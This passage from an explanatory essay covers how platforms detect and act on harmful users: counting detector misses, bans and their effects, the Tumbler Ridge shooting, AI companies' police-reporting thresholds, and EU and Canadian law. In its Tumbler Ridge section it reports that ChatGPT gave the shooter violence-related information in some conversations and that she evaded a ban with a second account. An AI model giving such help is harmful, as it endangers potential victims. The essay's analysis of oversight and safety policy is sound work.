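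They found that a detector may flag almost nobody who writes in a language it can barely process. A fairness auditor who counts only false alarms will conclude that the detector treats those speakers very well, when it is missing most of the people who abuse them.

### How could a platform count its misses?

A platform can count false alarms by investigating the users it flagged, but it can't count misses without knowing how many harmful users it has in total. A platform with a reliable way to find that out would have little need for the detector.

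The most direct method is a random audit, in which investigators examine a sample of unflagged users. In the example with 10,000 harmful users, the 942,500 unflagged people include 2,000 harmful users, or about one in 470. An audit of 1,000 people would find two on average, but about 12% of the time it would find none. Even then, there could be up to about 2,800 misses, because a standard rule of thumb puts the highest plausible share at 3 divided by the sample size, here 0.3%. With only 100 dangerous users on the platform, investigators would have to examine about 47,500 unflagged people to find one.

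Tonneau's team had a similar difficulty with tweets, which are much quicker to check than people. Three people read every tweet in each random sample of 20,000, but they found only 31 hateful tweets in the Kenyan sample and 430 in the Indian one, which had the most. An auditor can save effort by concentrating on users just below the cut-off, where misses are more common. But harmful users who write innocuously, whom the auditor most needs to find, get low scores, so this method leaves them out.

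How raters examine each person matters even more than the size of the sample. *Social Media Harm Abatement* (2025) describes how trained raters judge random samples of a platform's content against its policies. Raters who read only text will tend to miss the same people as a text-only detector. Suppose that 500 of the 2,000 missed users wrote something a careful reader would recognise as harmful, and the other 1,500 wrote nothing suspicious. Even if the raters read every word on the platform, they would find only those 500 and conclude that the detector had caught 8,000 of 8,500 harmful users, a sensitivity of 94%, when the true figure is 80%. Sanchez Viera and Khoury's test had the same weakness, because its harm labels came from a text filter.

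Better readers can't prevent these misses if the harm depends on who sent the message, as with the question about weekend plans. Sabadin and colleagues know of no public test collection that pairs harmful and harmless uses of the same words for grooming, coercion or scams, so a developer would have to build one to measure such misses.

Victims' reports provide evidence from outside the harmful user's writing. Three buyers can report Dana even though her adverts look perfect. A platform could take all the users it confirmed as harmful because of reports and check what share the detector had already flagged. That share is a fair estimate of the detector's sensitivity only if victims are as likely to report the users it caught as the users it missed.

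Victims probably don't report the harmful users a detector catches at the same rate as those it misses. Someone who has lost money knows it and has a reason to complain, while a child who thinks a groomer is a friend does not. Suppose the detector catches 80% of harmful users, and victims report 10% of those it caught. If the platform estimates sensitivity as the share of reported users the detector had caught, it will get 95% when victims report 2% of the missed users and 57% when they report 30%. The platform can't tell from the reports whether its estimate is too high or too low.

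Many people also never report anything. In *Understanding engagement with platform safety technology for reducing exposure to online harms* (2024), 67% of those surveyed said they had seen harmful content, but only 60% of those who knew about reporting had ever used it. The study cites a survey by Ofcom, the British regulator, in which just 20% of people who had come across potentially harmful content had used reporting. Some reports are malicious, so a platform has to confirm a report before it counts the reported user as one it missed.

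A company can ask a random sample of users what has happened to them. *Social Media Harm Abatement* reports that in one company's survey, 13% of 13- to 15-year-olds said they had received an unwanted sexual advance in the previous seven days, and 11% said they had been bullied. Such a survey reaches people who would never file a report, and its results don't depend on whether software would flag the messages involved. It can show a company that it is missing a great deal of harm, but not how many users are responsible or who they are, because it counts victims and one offender may have approached hundreds of children. It will also miss children who don't yet realise that anything is wrong.

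The third source of evidence is later outcomes. A platform can save its detector's scores, wait a year, and look up the scores of people who have since been convicted, banned or confirmed as fraudsters. Sanchez Viera and Khoury's study lacked this test, which could include users who wrote innocuously. For very rare harms, it may produce only a handful of cases, perhaps a single user who turned out to be violent. One case can prove that a detector misses people, but it isn't enough to estimate how often.

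Later outcomes can also make a detector look better than it is. If moderators investigate everyone it flags, they will confirm most of the harmful users it caught but learn of those it missed only by accident. In the running example, suppose they confirm all 8,000 harmful users who were flagged and learn of 5% of the 2,000 who weren't. The platform then knows of 8,100 harmful users, and its detector appears to have caught 99% of them. Banning flagged users also prevents the platform from observing whether they would have harmed anyone.

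A platform could avoid some of these biases by choosing users at random, ignoring their scores, and checking evidence that the users didn't write themselves. On a forum, it might pick sellers at random and ask some of their buyers whether the goods arrived, which would expose Dana if she were picked. This would still require many checks to find rare harms. It also works best when the victim knows what happened, and in grooming cases there may be nothing to check until the child tells someone.

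## What happens when companies act on people rather than messages?

When a company acts on someone it has flagged, how much harm a mistake does depends on the measure it chooses. If a detector wrongly sends Greg, who swears at his printer, to a human reviewer, the company wastes a few minutes of the reviewer's time. If the company wrongly sends the police to his house, the consequences for Greg could be serious. Companies therefore tend to ask for more evidence before taking harsher measures, though they often define that evidence loosely.

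They also face a practical difficulty. A company can close an account, but the person who opened it can often open another.

### The measures, from mildest to harshest

The mildest measure is a closer review. Under OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), software flags accounts or conversations using classifiers, language models, blocklists and other tools. A flag is enough to start a review, in which a trained reviewer reads the flagged passage, the conversation around it and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the case, pass it on for a fuller investigation or decide that the user has broken the rules.

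Sanchez Viera and Khoury wanted moderators to use their scores in much this way. But a review helps only if someone does it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing content among millions of ChatGPT messages.

A company can also limit whom someone may contact. Instagram announced in 2021 that it would make it harder for adults who had shown "potentially suspicious behavior" to find and follow teenagers. It gave the example of an adult whom a young person had recently blocked or reported. Blocks and reports come from the people contacted, so they can expose a groomer whose messages seem innocent. An uncle whose niece blocks him after an argument might also be flagged, but he would lose little.

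Identity checks are another fairly mild measure. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, may ask people to confirm their age or identity, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) reports that the company had begun asking some users by April 2026. A check links an account to a person, which makes a later ban harder to escape, but many harmless people will also have to hand over documents.

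Platforms issue strikes only after confirming that a user broke the rules. YouTube has long given first offenders a warning before counting strikes. The first strike stops a channel from posting for a week, the second for two weeks, and a third within 90 days removes the channel.

A strike system counts incidents and ignores everything else a person has written. A three-strike rule would ban Ben, whose three bad messages out of a hundred were too few to stand out in the average. It would also ban someone who broke a rule three times in 3,000 posts. Dana, the courteous fraudster, would have no strikes until a buyer complained.

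Companies usually base both suspensions and permanent bans on repeated breaches or a single serious one. OpenAI aims to revoke access as soon as it decides that someone has committed a "bannable offense". It may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The person can appeal. Breaking the rules in a conversation is enough for OpenAI to act, so it doesn't have to predict what anyone will do.

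Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. It received about 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, which is about 11% of the appeals but only 0.4% of the bans. Neither percentage is the false-alarm rate, because some wrongly banned people won't have appealed, and people who knew they had broken the rules had less reason to. The total also includes bans for using Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it, which don't show whether the user is harmful.

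A company can ban a whole group of accounts at once. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Cambodia-based network that posed as a dating agency to deceive young men in Indonesia. A scam like this is easier to recognise by looking at the accounts together than by reading any one flirtatious message.

Some companies also ban people for what they do elsewhere. The streaming service Twitch announced such a policy in 2021, covering severe misconduct such as sexual assault, terrorism and credible threats of mass violence. Twitch promised to act only on evidence that its staff or outside investigators had verified, such as screenshots, interviews or police filings. Meta's policy on dangerous organisations and individuals also considers people's offline behaviour, especially their ties to violence. These bans can work against harmful users who write innocuously, because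 they don't depend on what those users write. However, each ban requires an investigation, so a company can't apply them to millions of people.

The harshest measure is a report to the police. In cases involving violence, OpenAI's stated threshold for a report is an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and staff investigate further before deciding whether a case meets it. They have to judge what the user will do next, whereas a ban can be based on what the user has already written.

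Reports of child sexual abuse work differently, because much of the evidence is illegal in itself. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. About 84% came from software that matches uploads against known abuse images. Only 193, just over 1%, concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or an imminent risk to a child. That is probably partly because groomers talk to children on other services, but matching a known image is also far easier than recognising grooming.

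### Does removing people work?

The best evidence on bans concerns people with an audience. In *Disrupting Hate*, Meta researchers Thomas and Wahedi (2023) studied six occasions on which Facebook removed known members of banned hate organisations, and followed the people who had been in those organisations' audiences. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change over the same period in a group that the intervention didn't affect. This accounts for events that influence everyone, such as an election.

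On average, the audiences saw and produced less hateful content after the removals, and interacted less with one another. The people closest to the removed members showed signs of an angry backlash at first, but their engagement with hateful content also fell over time. The study relied on Meta's own data, so outsiders couldn't easily repeat it, and the company had an interest in the result.

After the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, Twitter carried out a much larger removal, banning about 70,000 accounts that had spread misinformation. McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *Post-January 6th Deplatforming Reduced the Reach of Misinformation on Twitter*, tracked the effects in a panel of more than 500,000 users. Misinformation fell among people who had followed the banned accounts, partly because those accounts were gone and partly because many other spreaders of misinformation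 left Twitter voluntarily.

The researchers warn that they can't tell how much of the drop the bans caused. The bans came within days of the attack, and the attack alone could have changed what people shared.

Three earlier bans, of the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones and two other provocateurs, came at different times, so no single event can explain all the changes that followed. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Deplatforming as a Moderation Strategy on Twitter* (Jhaver, Boylston and colleagues, 2021) found that tweets about the three men fell by about 92% on average. Their supporters' behavior changed much less. They posted about 13% less often, and the toxicity of their tweets fell by about 6%.

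Banned people can also move to another service. In *Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks*, Ali, Saeed and colleagues (2021) report that people suspended from Twitter or Reddit became more active and more toxic after moving to Gab, a loosely moderated network, but had a smaller potential audience there.

Whole communities follow a similar pattern. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2021), by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, examined r/The_Donald and an incel forum, which had set up their own websites after Reddit acted against them. Both had fewer posts, active users and newcomers after the move, but the language of The_Donald's remaining members showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation. A ban can therefore improve the original service while a smaller group becomes more extreme elsewhere.

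Companies can sometimes reduce hate speech by closing a forum without acting against its individual members. Reddit shut two hateful forums in 2015, and *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) found that more of their members than expected stopped using the site. Those who stayed used at least 80% less hate speech, as we'd expect if the setting matters as much as Cheng's trolling experiment suggests. But the researchers measured hate speech by counting words typical of those forums, so they would have missed anyone who expressed the same views in milder language.

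All these studies measure what people post, share or read. A propagandist does harm mostly by reaching an audience, so a smaller audience means less harm. But a groomer needs only one child, and Dana needed only three buyers. The studies don't show whether a ban would stop either of them from starting again under another name.

Some banned people return under new accounts. Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022), in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, collected 8,551 pairs of Wikipedia accounts in which the second belonged to someone banned under the first. The new accounts tended to have similar usernames to the old ones, edit the same pages and use similar language. But the collection contains only returns that somebody noticed, so a person who came back with a different name, interests and style would be missing from it.

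### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old woman killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and a teacher at the local secondary school and injured about two dozen other people before shooting herself, according to NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026). OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier.

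The fullest account of her conversations is The Wall Street Journal's *The Red Flags OpenAI Ignored Before a Mass School Shooting* (2026). A Chinese summary of the investigation, 凤凰网科技's *美媒披露2.8万条对话* (2026), reports that the newspaper analysed more than 28,000 messages from two accounts, beginning in August 2023. She imagined mass shootings in at least 39 conversations and wrote repeatedly about suicide, weapons and real-life violence. Some details from the chats later appeared in the case.

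In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged her first account, and the case went to a team that investigates serious misuse. About a dozen employees discussed whether to call the police, according to people familiar with the matter. Some thought the messages might point to a real plan and wanted to tell the Canadian authorities. Managers and lawyers decided against it, partly because they took the messages for fantasy and partly out of concern for her privacy. OpenAI has also said it considers the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause a family, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

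The company banned the account. Two weeks after the shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that staff "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was then the threshold for going to the police.

Two days after the ban, the user returned to ChatGPT with a second account, and similar conversations continued for months. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but it failed to connect the two accounts. The company discovered the second one only after the shooter's name became public, and then gave it to the police.

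Reports disagree about when she created the second account. According to 凤凰网科技, she already had it when OpenAI banned the first. NPR, citing court documents, reports that she created it afterwards. If she already had it, blocking new registrations would have made no difference, and OpenAI would have had to search existing accounts for any others she held.

ChatGPT often responded as its makers intended. By The Wall Street Journal's count, it tried to stop or dissuade her in more than 2,000 messages, and it repeatedly suggested that she see a doctor or contact emergency services. In other conversations, it gave her information related to violence.

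The local police also knew her. They had visited her home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. OpenAI knew about the conversations, but nobody had both kinds of information.

In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

### What the lawsuits allege

Victims and their families filed seven lawsuits in April 2026 and 30 more in September (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). They accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. The province of British Columbia has also sued (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice*).

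OpenAI had filed dozens of motions to dismiss the cases by mid-September, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026). IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) summarise its arguments, a less redacted version of which became public on December 7. No court has yet decided whether the main allegations are true.

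| Subject | The plaintiffs' allegation | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's answers | ChatGPT gave the shooter tactical help and guidance on weapons, and encouraged her | The plaintiffs quote the chats selectively; ChatGPT refused more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times |
| Changes to ChatGPT in autumn 2025 | The updates made it easier for her to get violent content | She complained about the updates and said she would use another AI model; her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90% |
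| Telling the police | Officers who already knew her might have recognised that they needed to intervene | The law did not require the company to alert them |

The replies don't fully answer the allegations. A chatbot can refuse 1,800 times and still give dangerous help at other times. But the plaintiffs chose the passages they quote, so those passages don't show how ChatGPT usually answered her. A judge has ordered the release of the conversations in the court papers (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026), but the complete logs were still under seal in early December.

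If OpenAI is right that her use fell so sharply, closer monitoring of her second account might have revealed less and less as the attack approached. She may have moved some of her conversations to another company's chatbot, though nobody has shown that she did. According to the lawsuit, she was still talking to ChatGPT less than three hours before she began shooting at the school.

### What the case shows about judging people by their words

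The Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages were alarming enough for software to flag her account eight months before the attack, and people read them. She was therefore not a harmful user who wrote innocuously, and the text detector worked if we judge it by whether it flagged her.

The staff then disagreed about what the words meant. Someone who describes a shooting in detail may be writing a thriller, working through a frightening thought or planning a crime, and the description can look much the same in each case. Readers can't tell what a person will do from alarming text alone, just as they can't from innocuous text like Dana's adverts.

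The evidence looks clearer now than it could have in June 2025. The 39 conversations come from both accounts and from the whole period, including the eight months after the ban, so the staff who made the decision could not have read all of them. The staff also didn't know that the user would kill eight people, and knowing this now makes it hard to read any of her messages as fantasy.

We also know about these conversations only because an attack followed. Other people have presumably written similar things to ChatGPT and hurt nobody, but OpenAI hasn't published how many. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether the managers ignored an exceptional warning or made a decision that would have been right for almost everyone else who wrote such messages. Because attacks are so rare, the chance of one could be low even after a very alarming conversation.

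Information from outside the conversations could have raised that chance considerably. The police knew about the guns and the mental-health visits, so the messages would have meant more to them than to OpenAI's reviewers. This is a good argument for a referral in a case like this one. The reviewers wouldn't have needed to distinguish fantasy from planning, only to recognise that they couldn't and that somebody else might be able to. A referral might still not have prevented the shooting, because the officers might have visited, found nothing new and left.

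The second failure was more mechanical. OpenAI had decided that this person should not use ChatGPT, but it banned only her account, so she kept using ChatGPT through a second one. A reviewer who didn't know about the first account would have seen only part of her history, and wouldn't have known that a dozen employees had already argued about calling the police. Connecting the accounts would have let reviewers judge the new conversations in light of the old ones, and her return two days after a ban for violent content was a reason to look again.

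So the case is weak evidence for reading text more closely. It is stronger evidence for linking accounts that belong to the same person and for sending doubtful cases to someone who has other information about that person.

### What AI companies now say about calling the police

CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that OpenAI's earlier policy was to have human reviewers read conversations in which users signalled an intent to hurt someone. If the reviewers found an imminent threat, the company would consider contacting the police. O'Leary wrote in her letter that OpenAI changed its criteria "several months" before February 2026. The new criteria allow for the possibility that someone about to commit violence won't mention the target, means or timing in a chat. Under these criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would report the account it banned in June 2025.

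That change apparently came before the shooting. But according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, the Canadian police confirmed only that the company had contacted them "after the incident". When a company lowers its threshold, it could also apply the new one to serious cases it has already closed. This would take far less work than searching all its users again, because reviewers have already identified those cases.

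OpenAI also promised Canada direct contacts with its police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and regular checks on the thresholds its software uses to flag violence. The rules it published in April 2026 keep the "imminent and credible" test but repeat that a user need not state a target, means or time. This will probably catch more people who are planning violence without spelling it out. It will also catch more people who are writing fiction, venting or unwell, because the lack of a stated plan now counts less in their favour.

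For teenagers in acute distress, OpenAI has the milder option of notifying a parent whose account is linked to theirs. The April rules describe no similar step for an adult who may be a danger to others, so if reviewers think a ban isn't enough, they must either call the police or do nothing more.

Anthropic promises to report child sexual abuse material and attempts to coerce or entice a minor into sexual activity, according to ConductAtlas' *Mandatory CSAM Reporting to Authorities*. It gives itself wide discretion over other harms. The privacy policy that took effect in July 2026 allows it to share personal data with the police if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property, according to *Anthropic's new privacy policy* (2026). This clause doesn't commit Anthropic to making a report and, unlike OpenAI's test, doesn't require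 the harm to be imminent.

Markus Brinsa, a technology executive who writes about chatbots, criticises this lack of a clear standard in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026). He describes two cases within six weeks in which Anthropic voluntarily reported a user, and points out that it had published no threshold for either. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after she told Claude about her violent ideas and the company reported her. The charge doesn't show that she would have carried them out, and if the police step in early enough, nobody will ever know whether a person would have.

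Anthropic has also reported threats against itself. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) found at least nine police reports in 2026 about threats to the company's staff and offices. Five concerned threats users made in conversations with Claude, and Anthropic gave the police information identifying those users. It did so even when its security staff doubted the threats were credible.

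Staff at both companies were unsure whether a user meant what they had written. OpenAI's managers kept the matter inside the company, while Anthropic went to the police. Anthropic's choice is easier to understand when its own employees were the targets, but in those cases the possible victim also decided how seriously to take the threat. The people named in the reports may have faced a police investigation over threats that even Anthropic's security staff didn't believe.

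Companies are mostly under pressure to report more people. On December 3, 2026, a coalition of American prosecutors urged OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies in a letter to do more to stop people from using their services to plan gun violence, according to AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). A company that fails to report a future killer may face dozens of lawsuits and months of news coverage, but if it reports a harmless person, usually only that person and their family will know.

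Published figures don't yet show how often such reports are justified. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, and 28 emergency requests for data from governments. It doesn't include the number of users OpenAI reported to the police over possible violence. Outsiders would need that number and some record of what the police found to judge the new threshold.

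## When is it lawful and fair to act on a prediction about a person?

OpenAI and Anthropic set their own thresholds for banning and reporting people, but European Union law limits what a company may do to someone because of a prediction. Canada is debating what a chatbot company must do when a user talks about killing someone.

Three of the invented users from earlier sections show how the rules work. Suppose they all live in the EU and use the same large forum.

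- Greg swears at his printer so often that a detector puts him in the top 1% of users for psychopathy. He has never broken a rule.
- Ben has posted 100 messages. Three were public replies in which he threatened to burn down the same woman's house. Moderators confirmed all three and warned him after the second.
- Dana writes courteous adverts for camera lenses. Three buyers have reported that she took their money and sent nothing.

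### Predicting crime from personality

Since February 2, 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act has banned using AI to predict whether a person will commit a criminal offence, if the prediction is based solely on profiling or on the person's traits and characteristics. Profiling means using software to evaluate aspects of someone's life, such as their reliability or behaviour, from personal data. The ban exists because, according to the Act's preamble, people should be judged on what they actually do.

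Whether the ban protects Greg from a psychopathy score based on swearing depends on who is scoring him and why. The fullest explanation of the ban is in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which are not binding because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

In the Commission's view, the ban can cover a private company if the law gives it police powers, if the police ask it to make predictions for them, or if it has a legal duty to assess people's risk of committing particular crimes, as banks do for money laundering. The ban doesn't cover a company that profiles customers for safety or ordinary business without aiming to predict a specific crime. So the police probably couldn't use Greg's score to predict whether he will commit a crime, but the forum probably could use it to keep discussions civil.

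A detector built to find groomers is harder to classify. Grooming is a specific crime, and the software's whole purpose is to predict it. The platform could argue that it is only protecting its own users, and that the detector relies on what people wrote to children as well as on their personality. Under the guidelines, such additional evidence must be "real, substantial and meaningful" to take a system outside the ban.

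The ban also has an exception for AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. Dana's three payments and three missing parcels are such facts, so an investigator could use software to search her other sales. Text can qualify too. In one of the Commission's examples, the police suspect two people of planning an armed robbery and have verified that both took part in online chats about buying guns. Ben's threats qualify, but Greg's swearing doesn't, because it isn't evidence of any crime.

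The related ban on "social scoring" may protect Greg better, because it applies to private companies generally. It prohibits scoring people on their behaviour or personality over time if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context or out of proportion to what they did. The Commission accepts that platforms may profile users for safety if they use relevant data and the consequences are proportionate to the user's misbehaviour. Greg hasn't misbehaved, so it is hard to see what penalty would be proportionate.

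### When software decides alone

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a practice that escapes the Act's bans may still break other laws. The most important one here is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Its Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes about people without meaningful human involvement, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on the person.

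Losing a forum account might not count as significant if Greg only chats there, but it very likely would if he sells cameras through it for a living.

Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by another law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision. In November 2025, the Commission proposed making the contract exception easier to use.

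A company can't escape the rule by having a moderator click "approve" on everything the software recommends. In a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency, the Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on it to refuse a loan. By the same reasoning, a firm that sells psychopathy scores to platforms could be making the decision itself if the platforms ban whoever scores highly.

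### Suspending people for what they post

Article 23 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms to suspend, for a reasonable period and after a warning, people who frequently post "manifestly illegal" content. Content is manifestly illegal if an ordinary person could see that it is illegal without any real analysis. Small companies are exempt.

Before suspending anyone, the platform has to consider the number of illegal posts, their share of the person's posts, how serious they were and, where it can tell, what the person intended. Ben's three illegal posts out of 100 are not a large number or share, but they are serious, he aimed all of them at one woman, and he wrote the last one after a warning. A platform could reasonably suspend him, although someone might argue that three posts are not "frequent". It could also ban him under its own rules,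 which can be stricter than Article 23.

Article 23 doesn't apply to Dana's adverts, because nobody can tell from them that she has no lenses. They are therefore not manifestly illegal, however many buyers she cheats. The forum would have to act under its own rules against fraud, after checking the buyers' reports. Article 23 also requires platforms to stop processing reports from anyone who frequently files manifestly unfounded ones.

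When a platform suspends someone for illegal or rule-breaking content, Article 17 requires it to explain why, including what facts it relied on, which law or rule applied, and whether it used automated tools. Article 20 then gives the person at least six months to complain, and software alone can't decide the complaint. A forum that banned Greg for his score would struggle to write the explanation, because he has posted nothing illegal or against the rules.

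Article 18 of the DSA, which predates the Tumbler Ridge shooting, also creates a duty to report people. A company that hosts users' content must promptly tell the authorities if it learns of anything that makes it suspect that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened or is likely to happen. Suspicion is a lower threshold than the "imminent and credible" risk that OpenAI looks for. Lawyers dispute whether a chatbot company counts as a hosting service, and therefore whether the duty covers private conversations with a chatbot.

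| Rule | Greg: high score, no violations | Ben: three confirmed threats | Dana: polite, three victims' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act's ban on predicting crime | Probably stops the police from using his score this way, but not the forum | The threats are facts linked to a crime, so the exception can apply | The payments and missing parcels are such facts |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Could make a fully automated ban unlawful | A human should review the decision | A human should review the decision |
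| DSA, Article 23 | No grounds for suspension | Suspension is justifiable after the warning | Doesn't fit, but the forum can enforce its own rules |
| DSA, Article 18 | Nothing to report | The forum probably has to tell the police | No duty, because the fraud threatens nobody's life or safety |

### New duties since Tumbler Ridge

The DSA doesn't require companies to monitor everyone to find dangerous people. Article 18 applies only to what a company already knows, so a company that never looks for them will have little to report. After Tumbler Ridge, Canadian politicians came under pressure to demand more from companies.

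The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June 2026. According to Barry Sookman's *Canada's Bill C-34* (2026), a chatbot covered by the bill would have to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, or talked about suicide or self-harm. It would then have to direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available at that moment.

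The bill treats such a user as someone who needs help. The Government of Canada's summary, *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, doesn't mention a duty to call the police. Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots* reports that companies would have to be open about their thresholds for reporting people in a crisis. GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms* adds that a new regulator could issue guidance on when to contact the police.

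This would be a modest change, because ChatGPT had already urged the Tumbler Ridge shooter many times to seek help, although the bill would also have required it to end the conversation. The rule depends on what users express, so it would not apply to someone who plans an attack without mentioning it. Publishing the thresholds might matter more, because outsiders could then check whether a company had followed its own rules. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy had called for such disclosure, arguing that companies make these decisions entirely in private.

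MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that in early December 2026 the bill was still before a parliamentary committee, which expected to turn to amendments in the new year. The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general had separately asked for a change to the Criminal Code to make AI accountable.

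Critics worry about monitoring. Before the bill appeared, Michael Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, responded to proposals to extend an earlier online safety plan to chatbots by arguing that nobody can identify dangerous users without analysing private conversations. He also recalled that the government had suggested mandatory reports to the police in 2021, which drew widespread criticism.

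The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, which a legal advocacy group has republished, argues that the bill would indirectly have a similar effect, because unclear duties and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue would give companies a strong incentive to monitor more conversations and pass more of them to the police. This is a prediction by opponents of the bill, but any fine for failing to report would add to the existing pressure on companies to report people.

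A stricter duty could also limit when platforms in Europe may act on a prediction. If an EU country required platforms to assess which users were likely to commit violent crimes, the platforms would be acting under a legal obligation, like banks that screen for money laundering. On the Commission's reading, the ban on predicting crime from personality would then apply to them. They would need facts linked to a crime before taking action against a user, and a psychopathy score wouldn't be enough.

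### What did the person mean?

Article 23 calls for considering intention only "where it is possible" to identify it, and often it isn't. Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2025) found in *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* that most definitions of online abuse include some notion of intent, as platforms' policies often do. Twitter's rules described hateful groups as ones that "systematically and intentionally" promote hateful conduct. Instagram may allow someone to share hate speech to condemn it, but asks them to make that purpose clear.

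Not every rule requires intent. TikTok's definition covers content that "intends to or does" attack people, so a post can break the rule through its effect alone. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some approaches focus on harm instead of intent, and they don't argue that intent should always determine the outcome.

They then reviewed 42 collections of abusive messages that people had labelled, to check whether detectors trained on them could learn anything about intent. In 20 of them, the instructions to labellers mentioned intent. In 15, labellers saw some context, such as the rest of the conversation or the author's profile, and in 14 they had to identify the target. Only three collections met all three conditions. A labeller who sees a single sentence has to guess what its author meant, and the detector learns from those guesses.

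The detectors used little context either. Wang and colleagues checked 168 papers on detecting abuse for ten kinds of information beyond the basic text. The most common, information about the user, appeared in 16 papers, and no paper used more than six kinds. One widely used model flagged "I'm going to kill you if you leave the dishes for me again" as a threat, much as a detector might flag Dana's joke about the Leica. The review covers research up to early 2024, and current language models are better at recognising jokes when they have the whole conversation.

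A person's intent in a particular act, such as whether Dana meant to send the lenses when she took the money, is different from their disposition, which is what they are generally like. A callous person can send a parcel late by accident, and a kind one can commit fraud. Even an accurate psychopathy score would therefore be weak evidence of what a person meant on a given occasion.

Conduct is usually better evidence. Dana advertised three lenses that she never had, which is very hard to do by accident. If she had owned them and shipped one late, a mistake would be plausible.

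Wang and colleagues also suggest that platforms ask people about their purpose before they post. This could make an angry person reconsider and help someone who is quoting hate speech in order to criticise it. A groomer or fraudster would lie, but the lie would be on record and could count against them later.

### The case for acting early

Companies have good reasons to act before they are certain. A person who has threatened someone three times may well do it again, and the woman Ben threatens shouldn't have to put up with a fourth threat so that moderators can be sure about him. In grooming cases, waiting for proof can mean waiting until an adult has abused a child.

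We can put the argument into numbers. Let p be the chance that a flagged person will do serious harm unless the company acts, H the harm that acting would prevent, and C the harm of acting against an innocent person. Acting does more good than harm on average if

p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + H)

If the harm prevented is nine times as bad as a wrongful ban, the company should act whenever p is above 10%. In the earlier example where 1% of users were harmful, 14% of flagged users really were, so the company should ban every flagged user, even though six in seven are innocent.

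Some people will accept that result, but it is harder to accept when the harm is rarer and worse. If the harm is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful ban, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. With 100 dangerous users in a million, 0.16% of flagged users were dangerous. That is above the threshold, so following the formula would mean banning almost 50,000 innocent people to catch 80 dangerous ones.

But H includes only the harm that a ban would prevent. If half of the dangerous users would carry on under new accounts, H halves, the threshold rises to about 0.2%, and the mass ban is no longer justified. A company using this argument therefore has to know both how accurate its detector is and how well its bans work.

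A platform can also choose a measure with a smaller C. For example, it could stop unknown adults from messaging children, or show a child a warning when a stranger asks to move to another app. These measures protect potential victims without anyone having to decide which adults are dangerous, and they work against groomers who write politely.

### Why a trait is a poor reason for a penalty

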